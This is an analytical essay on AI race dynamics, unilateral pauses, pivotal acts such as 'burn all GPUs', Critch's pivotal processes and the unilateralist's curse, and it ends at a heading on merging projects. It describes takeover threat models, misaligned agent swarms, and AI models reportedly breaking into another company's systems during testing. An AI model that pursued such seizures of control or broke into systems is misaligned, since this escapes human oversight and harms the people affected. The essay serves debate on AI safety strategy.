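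In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name). If he is right, and if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, people could download models capable of this 12 to 19 months after he wrote, or between about September 2027 and April 2028. Companies and governments would have roughly half a year between the first such models and the downloadable ones to repair the weaknesses that the first ones find.

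### Which developer is the least careful

The best-known ratings of developers' care come from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek each got an F. By December 2025 OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had risen to Ds, level with Meta and xAI, and Alibaba, a newcomer to the index, was last with a D−.

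If these grades are a fair guide, some of the least careful developers are not far behind the leaders. The two models that the AI Security Institute found to be four to seven months behind in cybersecurity came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, which both publish their models' weights. A careful leader would then have about half a year before a developer with much weaker safety practices could match it in cybersecurity.

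But the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can score well by publishing long safety policies that it doesn't follow closely, and one that publishes little may do more than its grade suggests. Chinese companies are also subject to domestic regulation and publish voluntary commitments less often. More importantly, no company scored above a D in either 2025 edition for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of AI as capable as people. A developer with a C+ overall may be much better than one with a D at preventing misuse of a chatbot but hardly better at detecting a scheming AI.

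Even a company near the top of both the safety ratings and the capability rankings can be the weak link. OpenAI was such a company in July 2026, when, according to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, AI models it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A lapse at the leading company can do more damage than the same lapse at a company six months behind, because the leader's models are more capable. The leader therefore has to be more careful than its followers to be equally safe.

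A careless developer far behind the frontier may pose almost no risk of catastrophe this year and a high risk next year, while a fairly careful leader already poses a moderate risk. A different developer can therefore become the weakest link even if no company changes its safety practices.

### The argument that stopping alone is useless

People usually cite the weakest-link claim as a reason to restrain careless developers, but some careful developers also cite it as a reason to keep building. On 4 June 2026, Scientific American reported, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up.

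The essay is much less favourable to one company pausing alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its statement that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the "least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, be able to check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

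Anthropic had already changed its own rules for a similar reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, once included an unconditional promise to pause if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, version 3.0 of the policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, drops the promise on the grounds that pausing while others go ahead without strong precautions could make the world less safe. Anthropic's leadership now decides whether to pause. Futurism also reported the change and presented it as the company losing its reason for existing.

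Felstead points out that every laboratory may believe it is the most careful and use this reasoning as an excuse to keep going, though at most one of them can be right. Felstead's example is the response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

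Anthropic's conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic of the weakest link alone. In the earlier example of five careful developers and one careless one, the total risk is 23.9%. If one of the careful developers gives up AI and the others carry on as before, the total falls slightly, to 23.2%, because one fewer developer might fail. Its departure makes the world less safe only if it had been reducing the risk from the others. A developer might do that by getting to powerful AI first and using it to protect people, or by influencing how its competitors behave.

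RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses a numerical example to argue for building very powerful AI first. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping unilaterally would then be a bad choice, even though continuing carries an appalling 20% chance of disaster.

The comparison assumes that Anthropic will win if it stays in the race. With three companies about level, it might have only a one in three chance, which makes the probability of a good outcome about 67%. The comparison also ignores the possibility that others would stop if Anthropic did. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If Anthropic were certain to win the race, stopping alone would be better only if it had more than a 57% chance of bringing about the joint slowdown. With a one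 in three chance of winning, that threshold falls to 19%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the case for continuing is much weaker in a close race than for a company with a secure lead.

Amodei gives more weight to influence on competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and responsible company leads others to copy its practices. In his main example, recruitment, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

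This is a plausible way for a careful developer to reduce other developers' risk, and it would stop working if that developer left the industry. But it doesn't clearly require the developer to be in front. Amodei says that the effect is stronger for a leader but still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade if even the best current practices are far from good enough.

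In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason for continuing, which concerns who gets AI rather than how carefully they build it. He argues that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone could accept this and still doubt that Anthropic needs to stay level with OpenAI and Google, since neither is an authoritarian power.

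### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The argument against unilateral pauses seems to discourage even limited steps of this kind. Anthropic delayed the training mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

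Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic used a public promise as cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle.

Even taken at face value, Anthropic's delay of one training run appears to slow progress very little, because its researchers are still looking for better methods with the models they already have. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

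In the same essay, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. The forecasters' estimates for these measures are much larger.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
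|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |
| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power | About a year for the rapid acceleration that AI-run research may cause |

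The waiting-period estimates assume that developers observe the wait the whole time AI is taking over AI research, so they describe a lasting rule, unlike the one-off delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and find that a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

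The benefit of Anthropic's delay to the rest of the world depends on what its rivals do. If they ignore it, the first dangerous AI arrives later by the length of Anthropic's delay or its lead, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic is two months ahead and loses three days, the danger arrives three days later. If OpenAI is already level with Anthropic, the danger still arrives on the original date.

The same estimate weakens the case against pausing, because a developer that loses three days of progress gives up only three days of its lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December, so the delay would close about 3% of that gap. Amodei called the delay very substantial, which may well be true of Anthropic's sales, since a late product can lose customers. But someone who accepts the forecasters' figure cannot also argue that this delay lets careless developers catch up.

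If Anthropic instead stopped all research for 90 days while everyone else continued at full speed, its 93-day lead over Kimi would shrink to three days, and OpenAI and Google would be well ahead of it. Any loss of safety would depend mostly on whether those two companies are less careful than Anthropic, because they would take the lead long before Moonshot could.

However, followers that rely on the leader's work might slow down when it stops. Suppose a follower loses half a day of progress for every day that the leader stops. After a 90-day pause, the leader's 93-day lead would be 48 days instead of three. Nobody has measured this effect. It's probably small when only one company stops, because followers can distil the other companies' models instead, but it could be much larger if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped together. The possibility of slowing followers outside the agreement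 gives some support to Anthropic's preference for a joint pause, in addition to fairness between companies.

Rivals may also choose to slow down. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, a hostile commentary on Amodei's September essay, Goertzel (2026) says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay's call for slower progress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and the White House pushed back. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to support tools for an international slowdown. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers commit to common limits until they can better understand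 and monitor AI.

These endorsements of joint restraint don't commit any company to matching Anthropic's delay. But they suggest that competitors' behaviour is less fixed than the argument against stopping alone implies, and that the complete failure of the 2023 letter may be a poor guide to how competitors would respond now.

Finally, rivals may respond by taking more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that can see one another's capabilities cut more corners when those capabilities are close. A long pause that let a careless follower catch up with the leader could therefore make both less safe, though losing three days is unlikely to.

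Lifland still favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, a careful company could spend its entire lead on safety, and less careful developers could still catch up before the risk was very small.

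## Pivotal acts that would stop all other developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a careful developer with a short lead can use it to protect the world only by stopping all other developers with a pivotal act. He argues for this in points 4 to 7 of "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* complains that people who accepted the weakest-link claim avoided for years the obvious conclusion that one of the first groups with AGI must quickly stop it from spreading.

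### Points 4 to 7 of "AGI Ruin"

In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Over time, groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can build it. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the disaster.

Suppose the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI halves every year. If the leader could build one today but doesn't, a developer with an eighth of the leader's computing power can build one in three years, and a developer with a thousandth can do so in about ten. These delays are much longer than the few months that separate the leading companies, but they are still temporary.

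Yudkowsky allows one exception, a complete stop to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. In 2022 he saw little sign of the cooperation this would take, though he has since come to support an enforced international halt. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on his list the same year in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Of the four who commented on point 4, three were undecided and one mostly disagreed. One of the undecided members thought cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough.

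In point 5, Yudkowsky uses step 3 of the weakest-link argument to reject building an AI too weak to hurt anybody. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

He concludes from this, in point 6, that the first developers to have AGI must do something very large with it while there are still only a few of them. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which nanomachines (microscopic robots) would find and destroy the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models.

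Yudkowsky offered this example as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop the other developers, not as a proposal. He thinks releasing nanomachines into the open environment would be needlessly hard to do safely, and that an easier act exists. But every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, and he expects that to remain true, so he uses an example he can disown if people object. He also uses it to test suggestions for aligning AI, by asking whether they would work on an AI able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many clever-sounding suggestions fail this test.

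Because he does not describe the act, nobody can check the plan itself. Readers can see roughly how much power he has in mind, but they can't judge the act's side effects.

In point 7 Yudkowsky denies that there are any weak pivotal acts. A weak pivotal act would use an AI too limited to be dangerous to do something people cannot already do without AI, and would prevent every other developer from building a dangerous AI. He argues that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If those people can't succeed unaided, they need an AI that can work out things they were not close to working out themselves, and such an AI is too capable for weakness to make it safe. He doubts, for instance, that having GPT-4 post well-informed scientific arguments on Twitter would stop any laboratory.

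Yudkowsky moves quickly from the claim that people can't do a task now to the claim that it needs an AI that thinks of things people can't. Some tasks are out of reach only because they take too much labour, which many copies of a fairly ordinary AI could supply. Others are out of reach because too few people believe in the danger, and experiments on weaker AI might persuade more people. Yudkowsky partly answers this with his next point, that an AI good enough at a hard task will usually be good at other tasks nobody wanted it to do, just as no one can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. That is a reason to be suspicious of a supposedly narrow AI, but it doesn't show that every useful AI is dangerous.

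The DeepMind researchers disagreed about point 7. Several agreed with it if a pivotal act means one powerful, sudden action, or if the standard is preventing any other AGI from ever existing. Another thought there might be technical solutions that don't require very general AI. One crux they identified is whether AI becomes useful for alignment and cooperation before it becomes capable of advanced deception.

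### What counts as a pivotal act

The official definition of a pivotal act covers more than stopping other developers. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the definition from Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered equally large harmful events, such as an AI killing everyone. In practice people used the word for good outcomes, and an editor changed the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to call the harmful events existential catastrophes instead.

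The page warns readers not to stretch the term. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would not count because it would not change the danger from AI. An AI that slightly advances mathematics, which slightly helps alignment research, does not count either. Without a strict definition, almost any research project could be called pivotal through a long enough chain of small benefits. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the warning did not have much effect. The term spread quickly from 2020 onward, including after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked up its meaning from context.

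Some pivotal acts in the official sense attack nobody. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI finds a way to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. A six-month lead would give each of them about 5,000 years to think about alignment. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* much prefers a similar idea to melting GPUs. But this would only give the researchers time to think. The weakest link would still be there after the six months unless they found a way to deal with careless developers or to make those developers' AI safe. The rest of the dispute is mostly about acts that stop other developers directly.

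### MIRI's plan for a minimal aligned AGI

In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described how it thought a pivotal act might come about. It worked backwards from a good long-term future, asking at each stage what would most likely have led there.

Humanity would need a stable period to decide what future it wants, because anyone who settled the question in a hurry would probably get it badly wrong. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the time in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected that ending it would require new technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other means of developing that technology. So a project would build an AGI, give it a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, and use the results to end the acute risk period.

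The AGI would be minimal, with only the capabilities needed for those tasks, because MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and every additional capability to make it harder. MIRI later clarified that "minimal" described the AI's abilities, not the effort put into safety.

MIRI also said the project would need to keep its research secret, have trustworthy leaders committed to the common good, and be far enough ahead of others to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would have to understand what problem each part of the system was solving and be able to explain why the whole system was safe. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. It presented the plan as the most likely path to success, which doesn't mean it thought success was likely.

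The need for a lead is now a serious difficulty because the leading companies are so close together that a project would lose its lead if it took two more years to understand its AI. MIRI expected most approaches to AGI to need delays of several years before anyone could align them, so it wanted developers to choose a more understandable approach from the start. It later acknowledged that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

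### Getting alignment right at the first attempt

An AI that can disable every other developer's hardware can probably do a lot of other damage. Yudkowsky compares running such an AI to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps working. A developer can train a chess program on millions of lost games, but it can't let an AI try to burn all the GPUs and fail a thousand times before succeeding, because people will notice. If the AI is misaligned and strong enough, the first failure may also kill everyone.

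In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but disagrees that they can learn little beforehand. He argues that they can build small models of the expected failures, test methods for detecting them and work on open theoretical questions. He worries more about institutions, because a company can make valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces it to do this work first.

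How much risk of failure a pivotal act could justify depends on what would happen without it. Let T again be the total risk of catastrophe if many developers carry on, and s the chance that the AI used for the act causes a catastrophe itself. Let q be the chance that the act really stops the others, given that the AI behaves. If a failed act leaves everything as it was, the total risk of attempting it is

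s + (1 − s)(1 − q)T

This is lower than T only if s is below qT / [1 − (1 − q)T].

| Risk without the act (T) | Highest acceptable s if the act is certain to work (q = 100%) | Highest acceptable s if it works half the time (q = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 23.9% | 23.9% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

These limits leave out any harm from the act itself, such as a war or the loss of every hospital computer that relied on a GPU, but they still explain much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That is reasonable for someone who thinks nearly everyone will otherwise die, but someone who puts that risk at 10% would find it appalling.

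His pessimism also counts against the plan, because he does not think anyone is on course to align such an AI. If T is 95% and s is 99%, attempting the act makes things slightly worse. The plan makes sense if careless developers are very likely to fail and a careful one, using AI of similar power at nearly the same time, is fairly likely to succeed. If most failures come from a flaw in methods that all developers use, the careful developer's AI probably has that flaw too.

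### Keeping other developers stopped

Even if an AI destroyed the world's GPUs, people would still know how to make more. In an online discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky said he would not call a nuclear strike on every chip factory in the world pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to produce AGI on the old chips. He would count it as pivotal if nanomachines melted the GPU farms and then prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one GPU in a network.

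Others in the discussion suggested ways to evade even the nanomachines. Ordinary processors can do some of the work of AI chips, and engineers could study what the nanomachines detect and design an AI chip that resembles something else. An actor with that much power could presumably respond to each evasion, but it would have to keep monitoring the world's computers, decide which ones to allow, destroy the rest and choose when to lift the ban.

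Those are the jobs of a government, and this agency would do them in countries that never agreed to it. An agency that decides what everyone may compute is already much of the way to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

A pivotal act that only delayed AI might still be useful. One participant pointed out that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would leave five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. On that view, the act wouldn't need permanent enforcement, though the people who carried it out would still have to survive the reaction of every country whose computers they had destroyed.

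Another participant expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team as soon as it acted, then force the team to use the AGI for their purposes. Yudkowsky agreed that even with alignment solved, he could not see how anyone would get into a position to act in anything like the current world. He could more easily imagine the head of DeepMind making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore than anyone aligning the AI. The other participant doubted such a pact would help, since larger states would be very tempted to seize the AGI from a small one.

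So the plan needs either the backing of a powerful state, in which case the laboratory is no longer really the one acting, or an advantage so large that no state can interfere.

### The harm done by intending to act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks a planned pivotal act can do damage years before anyone can carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers an organisation that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. For him, force includes violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to do so. The organisation might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to break their chips, generate mass media campaigns against them, or show what it could do and tell them to close.

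Rivals are likely to hear that a developer intends to stop them, because employees talk and change jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and even their lives, since an attack on a data centre might go wrong and hurt the people inside. They would also know that whoever reached AGI first might shut everyone else down. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks to reach AGI first.

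Armstrong and colleagues' racing model supports his point, because the danger grows with the enmity between teams. Losing to a competitor that intends to destroy your hardware is much worse than losing to one that only intends to outsell you.

The second harm is to the laboratory. It would have to recruit people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world, and Critch predicts that they would work badly with outsiders and become more suspicious of one another as the team grew. If they obtained a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he adds that the head of such a company would have to wonder whether an employee might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for what the employee saw as the greater good.

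Critch offers these as predictions and gives no example of a laboratory where they came true. Armies also recruit people willing to use force, and many armies remain disciplined, but they answer to governments, at least in principle, and have had a long time to develop rules about who may give which orders. A start-up planning to attack its competitors would have neither advantage.

He also finds a mistake in the usual argument for pivotal acts. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first group's AGI is safe, another group's probably will not be if the world lets other projects continue. But this does not mean that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Well before it could do that, the group will probably have developed surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders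 can help bring in regulation.

Critch thinks humanity should develop hardware-destroying weapons for emergencies, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them. In 2022 he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have adopted the idea, though he had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended it.

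### Critch's pivotal process and the replies

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses can physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and approved the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

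He thinks the process would be safer because it could change the world piece by piece. It might also be easier, since no one would need to alarm other countries or hire people who think like villains. He does not claim it will succeed, and says it would involve solving a great many coordination problems.

Yudkowsky replied in the first comment, asking Critch to describe "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" and how it would monitor every computer. He also asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether AI drones would kill their leaders, and who would control the drones. A plan can sound less frightening just because its author has left out the details. Yudkowsky wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

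Other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* found practical problems. Software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it and stop it from raising the alarm. One commenter believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still need an explosive charge, and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China. A strike triggered by a false alarm would then look a lot like a missile attack.

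Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions does not remove the need for force, because someone still has to decide what to do about a country that refuses. But it could greatly reduce the amount of force needed. If forty governments install emitters at home and two refuse, the coalition has a dispute with only two countries, and it can try sanctions and bargaining before anything worse. Critch's plan is vague about how to handle those last few countries, but under Yudkowsky's plan, a laboratory acting alone would attack all forty-two without their consent.

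John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a different objection, which was that Critch's first essay lists the difficulties of acting alone but doesn't try to show that they are greater than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still analysing the act without the intention leading up to it, and that no laboratory can prepare an invasive act without first spreading fear and panic among other laboratories.

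Wentworth is right to ask for a comparison between plans, since showing that one plan is bad does not make another likely to work. Critch is right that the comparison must include harm from attempts that never get as far as acting. Suppose acting alone would succeed 10% of the time and a joint effort 5%. If preparing to act alone also adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by making everyone race, acting alone may well be the worse choice. These numbers are invented, and neither Critch nor Wentworth supplied real ones.

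A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* made much the same observation about supporters of pivotal acts generally, writing that they know persuading governments is an option but are much more pessimistic about it than Critch is. Another commenter suggested treating the choice as a trade-off, in which a group with more technical power needs less political support and vice versa, and any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch preferred this to the either-or choice he had presented.

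Later events have slightly supported Critch's view. In a subsequent review comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Wentworth wrote that he should lose "at least some Bayes points" (credit as a forecaster) for his earlier scepticism, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI. He still expected no ban.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano agrees with much of "AGI Ruin". He thinks that powerful AI could well disempower humanity permanently, that it might do so through an abrupt coup, and that not building it is a difficult policy problem. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided.

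Christiano's main reason is that an aligned AI can reduce the danger from other people's AI in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive. It can speed up alignment research, so that less careful developers have better methods to copy. It can produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. It can also use up what he calls the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if good AI has already found the insecure computers and the easy profits, a later misaligned AI has fewer ways to gain power quickly.

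In the earlier arithmetic, the first two lower the chance that a careless developer fails, and the third raises the chance that others contain the failure. Yudkowsky thinks one misaligned AI that was powerful enough could kill everyone no matter how well other people had prepared. If he is right, using up the free energy achieves little.

This disagreement comes partly from different expectations about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that designs nanotechnology and suddenly overpowers humanity. Christiano expects that by the time any AI can do that, slightly weaker ones will already have transformed research or caused trouble in more ordinary ways. In that case, no laboratory would hold an overwhelming advantage while the rest of the world was still as it is today. Christiano also thinks people could check an AI's research proposals more easily than they could come up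 with them, as is usual in science and engineering. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify any proposal powerful enough to matter.

Christiano's other objection is political. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. Existing states would see this, correctly, as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how effectively they would respond. He accepts that getting governments to restrict computers by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards. He still gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

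That last comparison partly meets Wentworth's demand. If ordinary policy has, say, a 5% chance of working and Yudkowsky puts survival by any route at 1%, he should be working on policy. But the argument persuades only people who accept the 5% estimate, and Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them at length.

The eight DeepMind researchers were closer to Christiano and Critch. Point 6 was one of the four points on Yudkowsky's list that they disagreed with most. They agreed that somebody must end the period of acute risk, but not that a few actors must do it in a single unilateral act. One of them thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards, because a tiny group wants to build extremely ambitious AI and most people would support stopping it. On this view, the task is to help the majority get its way.

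A participant in the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* made a related case for defence, arguing that a careful project could deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, promise to shut down any AI that attacks people, and grow faster than its rivals by selling useful things. But the participant added that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the careful one, and its defences would then fall behind.

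### The unilateralist's curse

So far the argument has been about one careful developer deciding whether to act. But other developers will soon catch up, and some of them may also think they can save the world.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects them all. Each wants the best for everyone and acts if they think doing so would be beneficial. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic person. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them badly overestimates the benefits.

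One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other scientists who had noticed this may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

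In the mathematical version, V is the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error of their own. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, then a single person wrongly thinks a harmful action is beneficial with probability 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N does so is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and V is −1, so the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the error. One person then acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased. The formula has the same form as the one for total risk from independent developers, with errors of judgement in place of technical failures.

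A pivotal act fits this pattern well. Suppose five laboratories each have an AI that might be able to disable all the others, but none of the AIs is safe enough to try it. Four laboratories see something worrying in their tests and wait, but the fifth misses it or explains it away, and acts.

Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that the value of an action does not depend on who performs it, but one laboratory's AI could be safer than another's. They also assume that errors are independent. If all five laboratories use the same tests and those tests miss a problem, the laboratories will tend to be wrong together, so adding more of them makes less difference. Selfish motives make a mistaken act more likely, because a laboratory that would gain control of the world's AI by acting has a strong reason to find its own test results reassuring.

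People who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring better evidence before they act. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their own estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and each of four people only if it is above 1. With four people and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken act from about 50% to 9%. If the action is good, with a true value of +1, somebody still acts about 94% of the time at the higher threshold.

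But this works only if everyone does it. Suppose four of the five laboratories use the strict threshold of 1 and the fifth acts on any positive estimate. The chance of a mistaken act is then 23%, and the fifth accounts for most of it. If the fifth also tends to overestimate the benefits by one standard deviation, the chance rises to 54%, nearly as high as if nobody had been careful.

The weakest-link claim therefore also applies to pivotal acts, which were supposed to solve the problem. When several developers are ready to perform one, the developer that requires the least evidence will usually finish checking first. It acts while the others are still running tests, and if its AI works as intended, it shuts the more careful developers down. A careful developer that expects this has a reason to act sooner than it thinks is safe, just as the scientists in Bostrom's altered Manhattan Project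 went ahead because they feared Hitler.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation become less willing to act alone. They can do this by sharing their evidence, allowing for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic of the group, or leaving the decision to the group. In the paper's model, with five people and a value of −1, a majority gets it wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one person does. Bostrom and colleagues mention the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and did so until they met at Asilomar the following year.

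A vote on a pivotal act would be strange because most of the voters would be deciding whether to let someone else destroy their hardware. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether only those able to act should vote when an action affects millions of others. If the act would disable computers in every country, nearly everyone would be entitled to vote, and holding the vote would in effect mean asking governments.

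The principle can also prevent good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and presumably most people with access to them would have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks have sometimes done a lot of good, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Others could at least respond publicly to Ellsberg's decision afterwards, but there may be nobody left to object to a pivotal act that goes wrong.

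Their model also counts against Critch's process if it needs everyone's agreement. When any one participant can block an action, the most pessimistic judge decides instead of the most optimistic. If five states consider an agreement whose true value is +1, there is again a 58% chance that at least one mistakenly refuses. A coalition that can go ahead without the last few states avoids this veto, but must then decide what to do about them.

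Giving one body the sole authority to carry out a pivotal act would remove the unilateralist's curse among developers. This would require stopping every other developer from preparing its own act, and a government can attempt that only within its own territory.

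## Merging a country's developers into one government-led project

A government could stop the AI companies in its territory from racing or acting alone by merging them into a single project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar analyse this idea, which they call centralising, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define it as either combining all the existing AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. Davidson later said that centralising means only one project does pretraining, so strictly licensing several companies would not count.

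### How a merger would work

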